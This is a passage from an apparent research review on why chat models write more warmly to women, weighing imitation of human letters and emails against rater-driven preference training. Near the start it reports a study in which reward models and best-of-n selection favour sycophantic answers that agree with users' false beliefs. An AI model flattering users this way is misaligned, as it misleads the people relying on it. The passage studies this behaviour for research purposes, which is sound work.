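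Some evidence suggests that the formula at least gets the direction right. Shapira and colleagues tested it on sycophancy, which in their study means agreeing with a user's false belief. For each question, they had a model write 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for about 30–40% of questions. They then had a model write several new answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. On questions where agreeing answers had scored higher on average, choosing from more new answers made the chosen one more likely to agree, and on the other questions it made agreement less likely. These results provide little evidence about whether real training produces shifts of the predicted size.

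#### Training that stops early

The formula describes where training would end up, but developers often stop before that. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) derives how fast probabilities change during training in a simplified model with no penalty. With only two forms, its equation makes the log-odds of warmth rise at a rate of 2 × *p* × (1 − *p*) × *d*. Even with a gender-blind reward, the log-odds of a warm form that starts at 10% therefore rise almost twice as fast at first as those of one that starts at 5%.

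The effect is large in the running example. When the women's rate reaches 50%, the men's is only about 12%, and the log-odds gap has grown from 0.75 to 2.0. A researcher who examined the model then would wrongly infer that the reward depended on gender. The real effect is probably smaller, because this calculation treats letters to women and letters to men as separate. A language model uses most of the same parameters for both, so learning to be warm in one should carry over to the other.

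A weak penalty causes a different problem. If the model can't represent the ideal solution exactly, training may concentrate on a few high-scoring answers, according to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The gender gap then disappears if the model settles on one stock closing for everyone, but becomes very large if it settles on a different one for each gender.

#### Raters who like familiar wording

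Raters may also prefer text that sounds typical. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) studied 6,874 pairs of answers rated equally correct and found that raters considered an answer more helpful if a base model gave its wording a higher probability. If the reward includes α times the logarithm of the starting probability, the formula raises that probability to the power 1 + αβ. In the example with two closings, this multiplies the log-odds gap by 1 + αβ instead of adding to it.

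If the power is 2, the inherited gap of 0.75 becomes 1.5. A general reward for warmth that adds 6 to the log-odds then gives 83% for women and 53% for men, where the simple formula gave 98% and 96%. (The power of 2 is only an illustration. Zhang and colleagues estimated α at about 0.6, but from average likelihoods per word or word piece, so the figure doesn't carry over directly to whole answers.)

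The explanations are hard to separate in this case. The reward is gendered by the definition above, because the extra reward for warmth differs between women and men. But the raters needn't have any view about gender. They prefer what sounds normal, which depends on how people already write to women and to men.

#### Errors in the reward

A reward model may also reward things that raters don't much care about. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested this by exaggerating one surface feature of an answer at a time, such as by padding a concise answer with redundant phrases. They found that preference models rely too heavily on such features and traced the problem to patterns in the training data. A reward model could rely on friendly wording in the same way, and so reward warmth more than the raters did.

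Equal average rewards can also produce different rates of warmth. The example assumed that all warm closings get the same reward. When rewards vary, the highest ones have the most influence, because the formula takes the exponential before averaging. Suppose β is 3, neutral closings score 0 and every warm closing to a man scores 1. Warm closings to women also average 1, but half score 0 and half score 2. The log-odds of a warm closing then rise by 3 for men and 5.3 for women. If both rates start at 5%, they reach 51% for men and 91% for women. A researcher testing whether a reward is gender-blind therefore has to check the spread of scores as well as the mean.

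The last difficulty is that few comparisons are relevant. As Shapira and colleagues note, raters can teach a reward model to favour a trait only through pairs in which one answer has it and the other doesn't. For a gendered reward, the request also has to reveal someone's gender. Imagine a dataset of 100,000 comparisons in which 1,000 involve letters to a recipient of known gender, and 200 of those, half for women and half for men, pair a warm letter with a neutral one. Even if the raters had no preference, chance would typically produce a difference of about seven percentage points between how often they chose the warm letter for women and for men. With a β of 10, a reward model that fitted this difference exactly would shift the log-odds gap by 2.8.

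Besides those 200 pairs, a reward model would normally learn from the many comparisons in which gender is unknown, and these push it towards one general value for warmth. Scarce data therefore make a gender-blind reward more likely, unless the model already linked women with warmth before it saw any comparisons. Chance errors would also favour men about as often as women, so they poorly explain why all 13 models in Pauli and colleagues' audit differed in the same direction.

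## Letters, emails and other human text as a source

The imitation explanation needs human text in which people treat women more warmly or politely. That text also has to match the model's task, because it can involve women in three different ways:

- Text addressed to women, such as letters and emails, can teach a model how to word a message to a woman.
- Text about women, such as recommendations, can teach it how to describe one.
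- Text written by women can teach it how to write in a woman's voice, for instance when the user asks for a draft that a woman will sign.

Much of the evidence that researchers cite for imitation comes from recommendation letters or from studies of how women talk. Neither shows how people write to women. A letter may call a woman kind, but it is written to someone else, and the studies cover how polite women are to others rather than how polite others are to them.

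### Greetings, titles and closings

English letter conventions treat men and women differently even when the writer intends no warmth. A man is "Mr" whether or not he is married, while a woman can be "Miss", "Mrs" or "Ms". A business-writing guide from the University of Wisconsin–Madison tells writers to avoid "Miss" and "Mrs" because they indicate marital status, and to use "Ms." for a woman they don't know unless a title such as "Dr." applies. If a model imitates letters, its choice of title will depend on the age and type of those letters. But titles express formality, not warmth, so counting them can't explain why a model is more affectionate to women.

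Writers can also be less formal towards women by dropping their professional titles. Harvey, Butterfield and colleagues (2022), in *Patient Use of Physicians' First (Given) Name in Direct Patient Electronic Messaging*, studied 29,498 messages in which patients of the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, used their doctor's name in a greeting or closing. The odds that a patient used only the first name were 2.15 times as high for women doctors as for men (a log-odds gap of about 0.77), after adjustment for the patient's gender and the doctor's age, degree, training level and specialty. Harvey and colleagues couldn't check whether more of the women had invited patients to use their first names.

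A model that imitated these messages would write less formally to women doctors, but Islam found that Llama 3.3 wrote more formally to women. The tasks are very different, since Islam's messages had no named recipient. Still, the contrast makes it hard to argue that models simply copy one general habit in how formally people write to women.

The writer's gender also mattered in these messages. The odds that a woman patient used her doctor's first name were 0.57 times those for a man. Women patients wrote more formally than men, while women doctors received less formal messages than men, so a researcher who pooled all text "involving women" could miss both patterns.

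Greeting someone by first name can also mean different things. Trix and Psenka (2003), in *Exploring the color of glass*, examined 312 recommendation letters for successful applicants to the faculty of a US medical school. Most began formally ("Dear Dr Koop"), but 40 greeted the recipient by first name, and all 40 were addressed to men. Trix and Psenka took this as a sign of an in-group of male physicians. The pattern is weak evidence of a gender difference, because only about a dozen of the letters went to women. Even if women received first-name greetings at the same 13% rate as men, there would be about a 19% chance of finding none in that many letters.

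Neither result extends to affectionate closings such as "Warm regards", since both concern names. Studies of emotional words in email come closer to warmth.

### Emotional words in the Enron emails

Enron was a US energy company that went bankrupt in 2001. During the investigation, regulators released the mailboxes of about 150 of its employees, and the emails became a standard collection for research on workplace writing.

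In *Tracking Sentiment in Mail*, Mohammad and Yang (2013) used names to identify 41 of these employees as women and 89 as men, and left out the rest. They kept emails of 50 to 200 words, 19,920 from men and 12,125 from women. They then counted words from a list of about 14,200 that paid annotators had marked for associations with emotions such as joy, trust and fear.

Both men and women used more joy words in emails to women than in emails to men, while emails to men contained more trust words. The imitation explanation depends on patterns like this, in which wording varies with the recipient's gender. "Wonderful" was one of the joy words more typical of emails to women, and Llama 3.3 also used it more often to women in the audit by Pauli and colleagues.

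The other joy words include "baby", "holiday", "thanksgiving" and "massage", which have more to do with private life than with a warm tone. The trust words include "agreed", "confirmed" and "verified", which are common in business. Mohammad and Yang note that the collection is mostly official business but also contains personal communication. If the emails to women were more often personal, they would contain more joy words even if everyone wrote identical business emails to men and women.

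### Counting a convention in training text

To check whether warm greetings or closings are more common for women in a model's own training text, a researcher needs a corpus that the developer has published. The leading companies keep theirs private, but the training text of some open models is public. One such corpus, the Pile, includes the Enron emails. A count could go as follows:

1. Find letters and emails by searching for an opening such as "Dear" or "Hi" with a name, and a closing with a signature further down.
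2. Work out the recipient's gender from the title or first name.
3. Record the greeting and closing, whether the letter is business or personal, how the two people know each other and, where possible, the sender's gender.
4. Compare letters to women and men of the same kind, using log-odds.

*Dialog Structure Through the Lens of Gender, Gender Environment, and Power* (Prabhakaran and Rambow, 2017) offers a tested method for the second step. To assign a gender to thousands of people in the Enron emails, Prabhakaran and Rambow looked up first names in US records of baby names from 1931 to 1977, the birth years they expected for Enron's staff. They accepted a name only if at least 95% of the people with it were of one gender. For the 145 employees with the largest role in the collection, they searched for public records instead. This let them identify Kay Mann as a woman, whereas Mohammad and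 Yang had left Mann out because "Kay" was ambiguous.

The method still leaves out some kinds of letters more than others. The recipient's gender is clear from "Hi Mum" but not from "Dear Dr Koop", so a count will miss many of the most formal letters and include nearly all of the most intimate ones. If letters to mothers are more common than letters to fathers, this will make the total for women look warmer.

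The third step matters most. Suppose people warmly close 80% of personal letters and 10% of business letters, whatever the recipient's gender, and that 40% of letters to women are personal but only 20% of letters to men are.

| | To women | To men |
|---|---|---|
| Personal letters with a warm closing | 80% | 80% |
| Business letters with a warm closing | 10% | 10% |
| Share of letters that are personal | 40% | 20% |
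| All letters with a warm closing | 38% | 24% |

Overall, 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 10% = 38% of letters to women close warmly, compared with 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 10% = 24% of letters to men. The log-odds gap between these totals is about 0.66, although nobody in this example writes more warmly to a woman than to a man in the same kind of letter. A model that imitated the letters faithfully would close 10% of business letters warmly for both genders, so the difference in totals wouldn't explain a gap in a model's business letters.

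The totals do matter when the request is vague. If a user asks only for "a letter to Anna" or "a letter to Tom", a model that imitated its training text faithfully would have to infer the kind of letter from the name. In this example, it would write a personal letter to Anna 40% of the time and to Tom 20% of the time, and so reproduce the whole gap. If the gap comes from this mix of letters, it should shrink as requests give more detail about the relationship and the occasion. Many of the requests in the audit by Pauli and colleagues already specified a coworker, sibling or teacher, and the gap remained. However, a real model may not separate the two kinds of letter so cleanly. It could learn a loose association between women and warm closings from personal letters and apply it to business letters too.

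Totals can also hide a real difference. Suppose people close 90% of personal letters to women warmly and 80% of those to men, and 20% of business letters to women and 10% of those to men. If 20% of letters to women and 34% of letters to men are personal, and the rest are business letters, about 34% of all letters to each gender close warmly.

A careful count of how warmly people close business letters to men and to women could seriously weaken the imitation explanation. If a corpus large enough to reveal a difference showed none, a model's gap in business letters would have to come from another source or from inaccurate imitation. Finding a gap in the corpus would be less decisive, because the model could have learned the habit from text, but the raters grew up with the same letter conventions and may reward them. To show that the text caused the habit, researchers have to change the text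 and retrain the model, as the developers of the Pythia models did by swapping pronouns.

Recent corpora also contain text that chatbots wrote. If those chatbots were warmer to women because their raters preferred it, a new model could learn the habit by imitation even if no human writer had it. Counting only text from before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 would largely avoid this problem.

None of the studies of human text described here counts greetings or closings in a pretraining corpus. They cover narrow collections, such as one hospital group's messages and one company's email, so they can show that a habit exists in some human writing but not how common it is in a model's training text.

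### Greeting cards and a model without raters

Studying greeting cards avoids part of the problem with mixed collections, because researchers can compare messages written for the same occasion, such as a birthday. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Pretty Princess vs. Successful Leader*, collected 18,559 sample messages from eight websites, including the card company Hallmark's. They included 4,138 birthday messages for female recipients and 4,208 for male ones. A program sorted the words into topics. Appearance came up in 246 messages for women and 112 for men, and leadership in 47 for women and 134 for men.

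These differences are in subject matter, and complimenting someone's looks isn't the same as expressing affection. Affection was among the five topics most typical of women in both the Valentine's Day messages and about 500 birthday greetings from Twitter. But joy was among the topics most typical of men in the Twitter greetings, the reverse of the pattern in the Enron emails. Relationships also vary within a single occasion, so a message to a niece differs from one to a brother in more than the recipient's gender.

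Sun and colleagues then had GPT-2, a base model that OpenAI released in 2019, continue openings such as "Happy birthday mom!" No rater had judged its answers, but it wrote more about appearance to women and more about leadership to men. The contrast between the most masculine and the most feminine topics was about the same size as in the human birthday messages. It was about twice as large for Valentine's Day and more than seven times as large for weddings.

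GPT-2 therefore shows that a model can learn from text alone to write differently to women and men, but not that imitation exaggerates the difference. Sun and colleagues limited GPT-2 at each step to its most likely words, those that made up the top 10% of probability. If "beautiful" has a 12% chance after one opening and "great" has 11%, GPT-2 picks "beautiful" every time, so a slight preference in the model can become a consistent difference in its output. The sample of human wedding messages was also small, with 121 for women and 122 for men.

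### Human recommendation letters

The best-known evidence of gendered wording in professional text comes from letters of recommendation. *Gender and Letters of Recommendation for Academia* (Madera, Hebl and Martin, 2009) analysed 624 letters for 194 applicants to eight junior posts in a US psychology department. It counted communal adjectives, such as "kind", "warm" and "helpful", and agentic ones, such as "ambitious", "confident" and "independent". Letters for women had significantly more communal adjectives and significantly fewer agentic ones than letters for men. These differences remained after controlling for the applicants' publications, honours, teaching and years of training. A broader count of words about achieving, thinking and acting showed no significant gender difference.

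Communal adjectives made up only 0.69% of the words in the average letter, or three to four words in a letter of 500, but they may still affect an applicant's chances. Madera and colleagues removed the signs of gender from the letters and had six psychology professors rate how hireable the applicants seemed. Applicants described in more communal terms got lower ratings.

Trix and Psenka found larger differences in their medical school letters, 89 of which were for women and 222 for men. Letters for women were slightly shorter on average (227 words compared with 253). Fifteen percent of them lacked a basic element, such as a record of the applicant's work, compared with 6% of the letters for men. Twenty-four percent of the letters for women contained at least one "doubt raiser", compared with 12% for men. These could be faint praise, irrelevant remarks or hedges, such as "It appears that her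 health and personal life are stable."

Hedging with "perhaps you could" makes a request to a woman more polite, but hedging with "she appears to be" weakens the praise in a reference letter about her. A model that learned from reference letters to hedge around female names might sound more polite when it writes to women and less supportive when it writes about them.

Results vary by field. Eberhardt, Facchini and Rueda (2023), in *Gender Differences in Reference Letters*, studied 12,000 letters for more than 3,700 candidates for economics jobs. They found that writers were more likely to describe women in "grindstone" terms, which emphasise hard work and so reflect another stereotype rather than warmth. Mao, Glenn and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Show Gender Bias When Drafting Letters of Recommendation*, report that a systematic review found no significant bias against women in letters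 for residency posts in orthopaedic surgery.

In *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters*, Alexander, Pal and colleagues (2026) tested how much the wording of 8,992 letters for an anaesthesiology residency reveals the applicant's gender. They hid the names, changed all male words such as "he" and "father" to female ones, and trained language models to guess the gender from the rest. The models guessed correctly up to 68% of the time, but 69% of the letters were for men, so always guessing "male" would have done slightly better. Alexander and colleagues gave more weight to a score that treats both genders equally, and report that the models beat chance. Words such as "emotional" and "humanitarian" pointed to women. The remaining differences seem real but faint in any single letter.

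Madera and colleagues point out that they can't tell from the letters they studied whether the women behaved more communally or the writers only perceived or described them that way. The difference matters for judging the letter writers but hardly affects imitation, because a model learns to associate "she" with "caring" either way. It can then apply the pattern to two candidates who are identical except for their gender.

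### Recommendation letters written by models

In *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model* (2023), Wan, Pu and colleagues tested whether chat models reproduce these differences. They changed the names and genders in Wikipedia biographies and asked two models to write reference letters from them. ChatGPT produced 6,028 usable letters and Alpaca, a model from Stanford University, produced 4,228. For both models, the letters for men had a significantly higher share of agentic sentences. "Warm" and "emotional" were among the adjectives most typical of ChatGPT's letters for women, and "respectful" and "reputable" were among those most typical of its letters for men.

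If half of each model's letters were for women, the reported statistics imply a difference in agency of a little over a quarter of a standard deviation for both models. The program that classified sentences as agentic or communal learned from examples that ChatGPT wrote, so it may share some of ChatGPT's associations.

ChatGPT's letters for men were also more positive overall, by about 0.15 of a standard deviation. The letters for women thus used more communal wording but gave slightly less praise. This pattern is quite different from the one in the audits of messages to women, which is a good reason not to treat biased reference letters as proof of a politeness gap.

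Wan and colleagues observed that their results match research on letters written by people, and many readers took imitation to be the cause. In Scientific American's *ChatGPT Replicates Gender Bias in Recommendation Letters*, Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute blamed the bias on training data drawn from past human writing and suggested reinforcement learning as one way to reduce it.

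Alpaca does not clearly support this view, because it could have learned its habits from Meta's base model, from OpenAI's pretraining text or from OpenAI's raters. Its developers gave it supervised fine-tuning but no preference training, but the example answers they used came from an OpenAI model that had been through preference training.

Later studies are less consistent. In *What's in a Name?* (2024), Kaplan, Palitsky and colleagues published their hypotheses in advance, then generated 1,400 letters with GPT-3.5, using six short prompts and the 200 most common men's and women's names in the United States. Letters for women's names contained more words about other people with five of the six prompts. The differences in agentic and achievement words depended on the prompt, and some favoured women.

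Mao and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5.0 in October 2025 with 30 pairs of prompts for letters about an applicant called Hannah or Eric. Agentic words made up 2.1% of the letters for Hannah and 2.2% of those for Eric, and communal words made up 0.9% of both. The letters did not differ significantly in agentic, communal or polite words. When the researchers called every applicant Alex and changed only the pronouns, the letters for women had more "prosocial" words, such as "loyal" and "dependable" (3.3% against 2.8%, p = 0.003). But they tested about 30 categories in each experiment without correcting for the number of tests, so chance alone would be expected to produce one or two results below 0.05 each time.

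With only 30 pairs, their study could reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more, roughly twice the difference in agency in the 2023 letters, so it can't show that the older bias has gone. Larger samples give some support for a small gap in newer work. In *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026), a model wrote 400 essays about men and 400 about women from biographies. With a neutral prompt, the average share of agentic sentences was 61.0% for men and 59.1% for women, a difference that could be due to chance. A deliberately biased prompt sharply reduced the share for women but barely changed the share for men.

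*Compositional Bias Control in Large Language Models* (2025), however, describes a 2024 benchmark by Wan and Chang in which even the largest instruction-tuned models showed systematic imbalances between agentic and communal language. The studies use different models, tasks and word lists, so they don't establish a trend. If the bias in reference letters has shrunk, post-training is a plausible reason. Mao and colleagues suggest that later optimisation and filtering may have reduced the influence of biased text.

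### Polite speech by women, in English, Japanese and Korean

In the Enron emails, Prabhakaran and Rambow found that male managers used significantly more overt displays of power towards subordinates, and female managers significantly fewer. This could teach a model to write softer instructions when the sender is a woman, but it wouldn't by itself teach the model to write more gently to women.

Japanese and Korean provide a clearer test of whether models learn such associations, because verb endings in both languages mark politeness. In Japanese, "I will study" can end in the plain "suru" or the more polite "shimasu". Steinborn, Maronikolakis and Schütze (2023), in *Politeness Stereotypes and Attack Vectors*, studied masked language models, which learn by filling in hidden words in ordinary text. Their training uses no raters or example answers, so any association must come from the text.

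The researchers took the ten most downloaded suitable models for each language and gave them sentences of the form "___ said '(I) will study.'" They varied the verb and its politeness, which gave 4,260 sentences in Japanese and 3,852 in Korean, and measured

log probability of "she" − log probability of "he"

On average, "he" was more likely at every level of politeness, but the difference varied significantly. Polite informal speech was the most favourable to "she" in both languages, while rude speech and formal speech were more favourable to "he". Steinborn and colleagues also varied the politeness of the narrator's verb "said" and found that polite informal narration was again associated with "she". In Korean, honorific narration, which raises the status of the person described, was the most strongly associated with "he".

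The masked models predicted gender from politeness, whereas a chat model chooses how polite to be after seeing gender. If a model's probabilities are consistent, the association is equally strong in both directions. For example, if polite wording doubles the odds of "she" over "he", then replacing "he" with "she" doubles the odds of polite wording over the alternative wording. Masked models don't guarantee consistent probabilities, so this symmetry is only approximate, but it makes the result relevant to models that write.

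This is some of the best evidence that text alone can teach a model to associate women with a particular kind of politeness. It also complicates the claim that models associate women with politeness in general. Linguists report that Japanese and Korean speakers expect women to use more honorifics than men, yet the models associated honorific speech with men. One reason may be that speakers normally use these honorifics to elevate someone else, so they sound awkward in a sentence about what the speaker will do.

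The sentences cover speech by women and speech about women, but none is addressed to a woman, whereas an email that a chat model drafts to a woman is.

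## What human raters reward

Preference training can only teach a model what is in its raters' choices. Raters could have caused the politeness gap only if they noticed the gender of the user, the recipient or the person described, compared answers that differed in warmth, and chose the warmer one more often when a woman was involved. Researchers have studied which answers people like and how men and women differ as raters, but have paid much less attention to whether raters' preferences change with the gender in the request.

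### Whether raters see a gender cue

The rater explanation is simplest for messages that a model drafts for a user. If the user asks for a letter to a sister, the rater sees the word "sister" and the reward model receives it as input. Companies publish few of their rater comparisons, so outsiders don't know how many involve such requests.

One public dataset, PRISM, records the gender of its raters. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries and had them hold 8,011 conversations with 21 models. Participants wrote their own opening prompt, saw up to four replies, and rated each on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The instructions steered most conversations towards the participant's values or controversial subjects, so participants probably seldom asked for a letter or an email.

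In PRISM, users rate the replies to their own prompts, but those prompts may not reveal their gender. If women preferred warmer replies than men did, a reward model trained on both groups' ratings would get conflicting labels for similar requests and learn something close to an average. It could learn to reward warmth more for women only if their requests were also recognisably different from men's.

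Kirk and colleagues found that women and non-binary people discussed gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men. Besides topic, writing style could be a cue, since Van Koevering and Field showed that models respond to it. A model could therefore become warmer to users who write like women even if nobody stated a gender. But this wouldn't explain a gap in drafted emails, where the cue is the recipient.

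### Whether raters like warmth at all

Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HumT DumT*, examined five preference datasets, including PRISM and the comparisons that Bai and colleagues collected for Anthropic. They found that the preferred answers were, on average, less warm, more socially distant and less feminine in tone than the rejected ones. This contradicts the assumption, often paired with the rater explanation, that people like friendly chatbots.

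The warmth score compares the probability GPT-2 assigns to a text after phrases such as "The friend said" and "The mentor said" with the probability it assigns after phrases such as "The stranger said" and "The examiner said". The femininity score compares "She said" with "He said" in the same way, so it reflects the apparent gender of the speaker, not of the person addressed. Both scores use only the first 300 characters of each text, so they include an opening such as "Happy to help!" but not the closing of a long letter.

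These averages don't prove that raters dislike warmth. In one pair that Cheng and colleagues print, a small Llama model answered a programming question with "No problem, I can help you with that!", while Claude started listing solutions. A rater who chose Claude's answer may have just wanted the solutions. Preferences also varied with the subject. For greetings, the preferred replies in PRISM sounded slightly more human than the rejected ones, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

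A small training experiment is consistent with the averages. Cheng and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct with DPO on 500 randomly chosen preference pairs, and its answers became less human-like in tone. Human-like tone is broader than warmth, but the two were correlated (r = 0.45). They also trained a version on pairs where the preferred answer was less human-like. When people compared this version with the original model, they preferred it for 40% of prompts and the original for 36%, a difference that could be due to chance. Some liked the original because it was "friendly", while others found it "too friendly".

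Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, reanalysed 29,347 PRISM ratings, comparing replies to the same prompt and controlling for which model wrote each one. Of the 12 features they measured, which included positive sentiment and phrases of praise, length had the strongest association with ratings. Replies one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher on the 100-point scale. Greater relevance to the prompt was associated with 3.7 more points, and refusals or phrases such as "as an AI" with 2.1 fewer. Raters seem to have cared mainly about getting a full answer to their question, although a preference for length could indirectly favour warmth, because pleasantries make replies longer.

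If raters disliked warmth toward women and men equally, preference training would make the model cooler to both without changing the log-odds gap. The general friendliness of chat models would then have to come from something else, such as example answers. However, most of these data concern replies to a user, and a person who finds a chatbot's sympathy irritating may still want it to write a warm email to a friend.

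Zhao and Hawkins studied feedback in scenarios where someone asks for an opinion on a performance or a piece of work, such as a presentation. The person responding has a true opinion of zero to three hearts and may want to be informative, to make the other person feel good, or both. People and three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B) wrote the feedback, and 156 evaluators chose between a human response and a model's.

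The evaluators chose the model's response in 66% of trials. Their preference was strongest when the goal was to be informative, which one wouldn't expect if they were simply rewarding kindness. The models also used more hedging and other negative politeness than people did when the feedback was favourable. But the mix of politeness strategies didn't differ significantly between the chosen and rejected responses (p = 0.087), and a program trained to tell them apart was right only 54% of the time. Zhao and Hawkins guess that evaluators may have paid little attention to the stated goal and picked whichever response sounded nicer. Their analysis separates the results by goal and by number of hearts, but not by the gender of the person receiving the feedback.

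### Women and men as raters

*When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023) presents POPQUORN, the largest study of how a rater's background affects politeness judgements. It used 1,372 emails from the Enron collection and 2,346 versions that other participants had rewritten to sound more polite. Pei and Jurgens asked 506 people, drawn from a sample that matched the US population in sex, age and race, to imagine that each email they read came from a colleague and to rate its politeness from 1 to 5. They collected 25,042 ratings of the 3,718 emails.

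Agreement among raters was modest, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.43, where 1 is perfect agreement. Pei and Jurgens then estimated how each rater characteristic shifted the ratings, with the email and the other characteristics held constant.

| Raters | Compared with | Difference in politeness rating |
|---|---|---|
| Women | Men | −0.042 |
| Black | Asian | +0.192 |
| White | Asian | +0.060 |
| College degree | High school degree | −0.145 |
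| Aged 50–54 | Aged 18–25 | +0.305 |

The gender difference is statistically significant (p = 0.002) but tiny. The rewritten emails scored 0.8 points higher than the originals, a gap about 19 times as large as the gender difference.

Even a larger difference might not affect preference training. If women rate every email 0.042 points lower than men do, both groups still rank the emails in the same order, and a preference pair records only which answer the rater preferred. POPQUORN also measures perceived politeness, not which email people would rather send or receive. Most importantly, the comparison is between female and male raters, not between emails addressed to women and emails addressed to men. Female and male raters with identical tastes could still produce a gendered reward if they all wanted letters to women to be warmer.

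The rewritten emails suggest what ordinary people mean by "polite" at work. They were 26% longer than the originals, and a program scored them as 88% more formal but only 25% more positive. Raters who reward politeness in a work email may therefore be rewarding formality more than affection.

Direct tests have found little evidence that women prefer warmer chatbots more than men do. Cheng and colleagues found no statistically significant gender differences in PRISM raters' preference for human-like tone. *Mind the Style* (2026) tested chatbot communication styles in an experiment and found that the effect of a friendly style on users' satisfaction and task success didn't differ significantly between women and men. The results leaned towards a larger benefit for women, but the analysis was exploratory.

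Other characteristics of raters may matter more. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, had 23,404 people in the United States and Britain compare 28 models. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. The researchers didn't recruit or analyse participants by gender.

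Kirk and colleagues did find one effect of raters' gender. They simulated choosing one model for everyone using the ratings of 100 randomly chosen American men, and compared the result with using the ratings of 100 people from a representative sample. The men's choices tended to be worse for the population as a whole. So the make-up of a rater pool can affect which model is chosen, but we can't tell from the simulation whether tone influenced the choice.

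### The recipient's gender

No study of chat-model raters appears to have measured whether their preference for warmth depends on the recipient's gender, although this is the rater explanation's most important assumption.

Pauli and colleagues showed people pairs of messages that Llama 3.3 had written, one for a woman and one for a man. They asked which message sounded "warmer, more emotional, or more caring", not which was better, so they didn't directly measure preference. Readers might find the woman's message warmer and still prefer the man's version for both recipients. The two messages also answered different requests, whereas a preference pair contains two answers to the same request.

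PRISM can't easily fill the gap because it records the gender of raters but not of recipients. A researcher could search it, or a larger public dataset, for requests that mention a wife, a brother or a named colleague, and compare how often raters preferred the warmer reply for each gender. There would probably be few usable pairs.

### The parallel case of "delve"

The best-studied attempt to trace a habit of wording to raters concerns words that chat models overuse in scientific writing, such as "delve" and "intricate". In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) began with 26.7 million abstracts from PubMed, a database of mainly biomedical research. They identified 21 words that had become much more common between 2020 and 2024 for no obvious reason, and that GPT-3.5 used more than human authors did. "Delves" rose from 0.21 to 14.38 uses per million words.

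Juzek and Ward's attempts to find the source of words such as "delve" were inconclusive. The words were far rarer in news text, Wikipedia and older scientific abstracts than in the model's writing, so simple imitation of such sources seemed unlikely. Some commentators had suggested that the words came from the English of raters in countries such as Nigeria, but Juzek and Ward found no variety of English that used them especially often. They also asked 201 people in India to choose between abstracts with and without the words. The 607 relevant ratings left after exclusions showed no significant preference overall (p = 0.174). Participants tended to reject abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence, perhaps because they already associated it with AI.

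A follow-up study, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025), first compares the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.2 3B. Each model was given the first halves of 9,853 abstracts and wrote the rest. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the base model's text and 51.4 times in the Instruct model's. Preference training may have caused the difference, but the Instruct model had also been through supervised fine-tuning and safety training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of preference training.

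They then tested whether people prefer the words that had become more common:

1. The Instruct model wrote 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts from the same keywords.
2. Juzek and Ward removed versions that were too long or too short, along with any that contained the 21 words from their first study, because readers might recognise those as signs of AI.
3. They scored the remaining 8,710 versions by how many of the Instruct model's favoured words they contained, and gave more weight to words whose use had risen most.
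4. They kept the 30 pairs with the largest differences in score, matched for length.
5. They recruited 400 people, 90% of them in Africa and the rest in Southeast Asia, to resemble the workers whom AI companies often hire, and asked which version they preferred.

In the 4,039 ratings that remained after exclusions, people chose the version with more of the favoured words 52.4% of the time. Juzek and Ward report that this differs significantly from an even split (p < 0.01), but their test treats every rating as independent, when people each rated many pairs, all drawn from the same 30. Their second analysis allows for this, but its reported test compares the preference with 0% rather than 50%. Its figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so 52.4% is only about 1.5 standard errors above an even split, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

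People didn't always like the words whose use rose most. Participants chose the high-scoring version only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% for the other pairs. Llama's own raters may have felt differently before such words became notorious. Still, the experiment doesn't explain why the Instruct model used "nuanced" more than 80 times as often.

A preference as slight as 52.4% could matter if it is real. The training formula given earlier multiplies the reward by β, so with a β of 10 (a penalty of 0.1 for drifting from the starting model), this preference would multiply the odds of the preferred wording by about 2.6. The "delve" studies are therefore a useful model for research on politeness, where raters' preferences may be just as faint. Researchers could count warm closings before and after post-training and have people choose between warm and neutral versions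 of the same letter.

A preference among raters for "delve" in every abstract could explain the word's overuse, but a preference for "Warm regards" in every letter wouldn't explain the politeness gap, because it would reward the phrase equally for women and men. To test whether raters' preferences depend on gender, researchers would have to show them each pair of letters twice, once with a woman's name and once with a man's, and compare the two preferences.

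Detecting a 52.4% preference against an even split takes about 3,400 independent ratings for an 80% chance of success. Detecting a 2.4-point difference between letters to women and letters to men takes about 13,600 ratings, or 6,800 for each gender. Juzek and Ward chose the most extreme pairs they could find, so the preference would probably be weaker in an ordinary set of comparisons.

### Hurried raters and written guidelines

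Juzek and Ward hypothesize in both studies that raters who are short of time may judge a text by its words because that is quicker than judging its content. This is hard to test because companies often hire raters who are badly paid and under pressure, and researchers can't ethically reproduce those conditions.

Inattention was common in the 2025 experiment, even though it paid about $15 an hour. Juzek and Ward excluded 187 of the 400 participants, 158 of them for failing attention checks. People may take more care over their own conversations, which are less dull than reading 25 pairs of research summaries. Petrova and colleagues let participants choose their own topics and had a model flag low-effort messages, and they removed fewer than 1.6% of the sample. The two studies used different standards, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

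Raters in a hurry would probably favour pleasant wording for everyone. Haste would lead to a gender gap only if raters also used gender as a shortcut, for instance by accepting a tender letter to a woman but questioning the same letter to a man. This is plausible, but the studies of hurried raters didn't test it.

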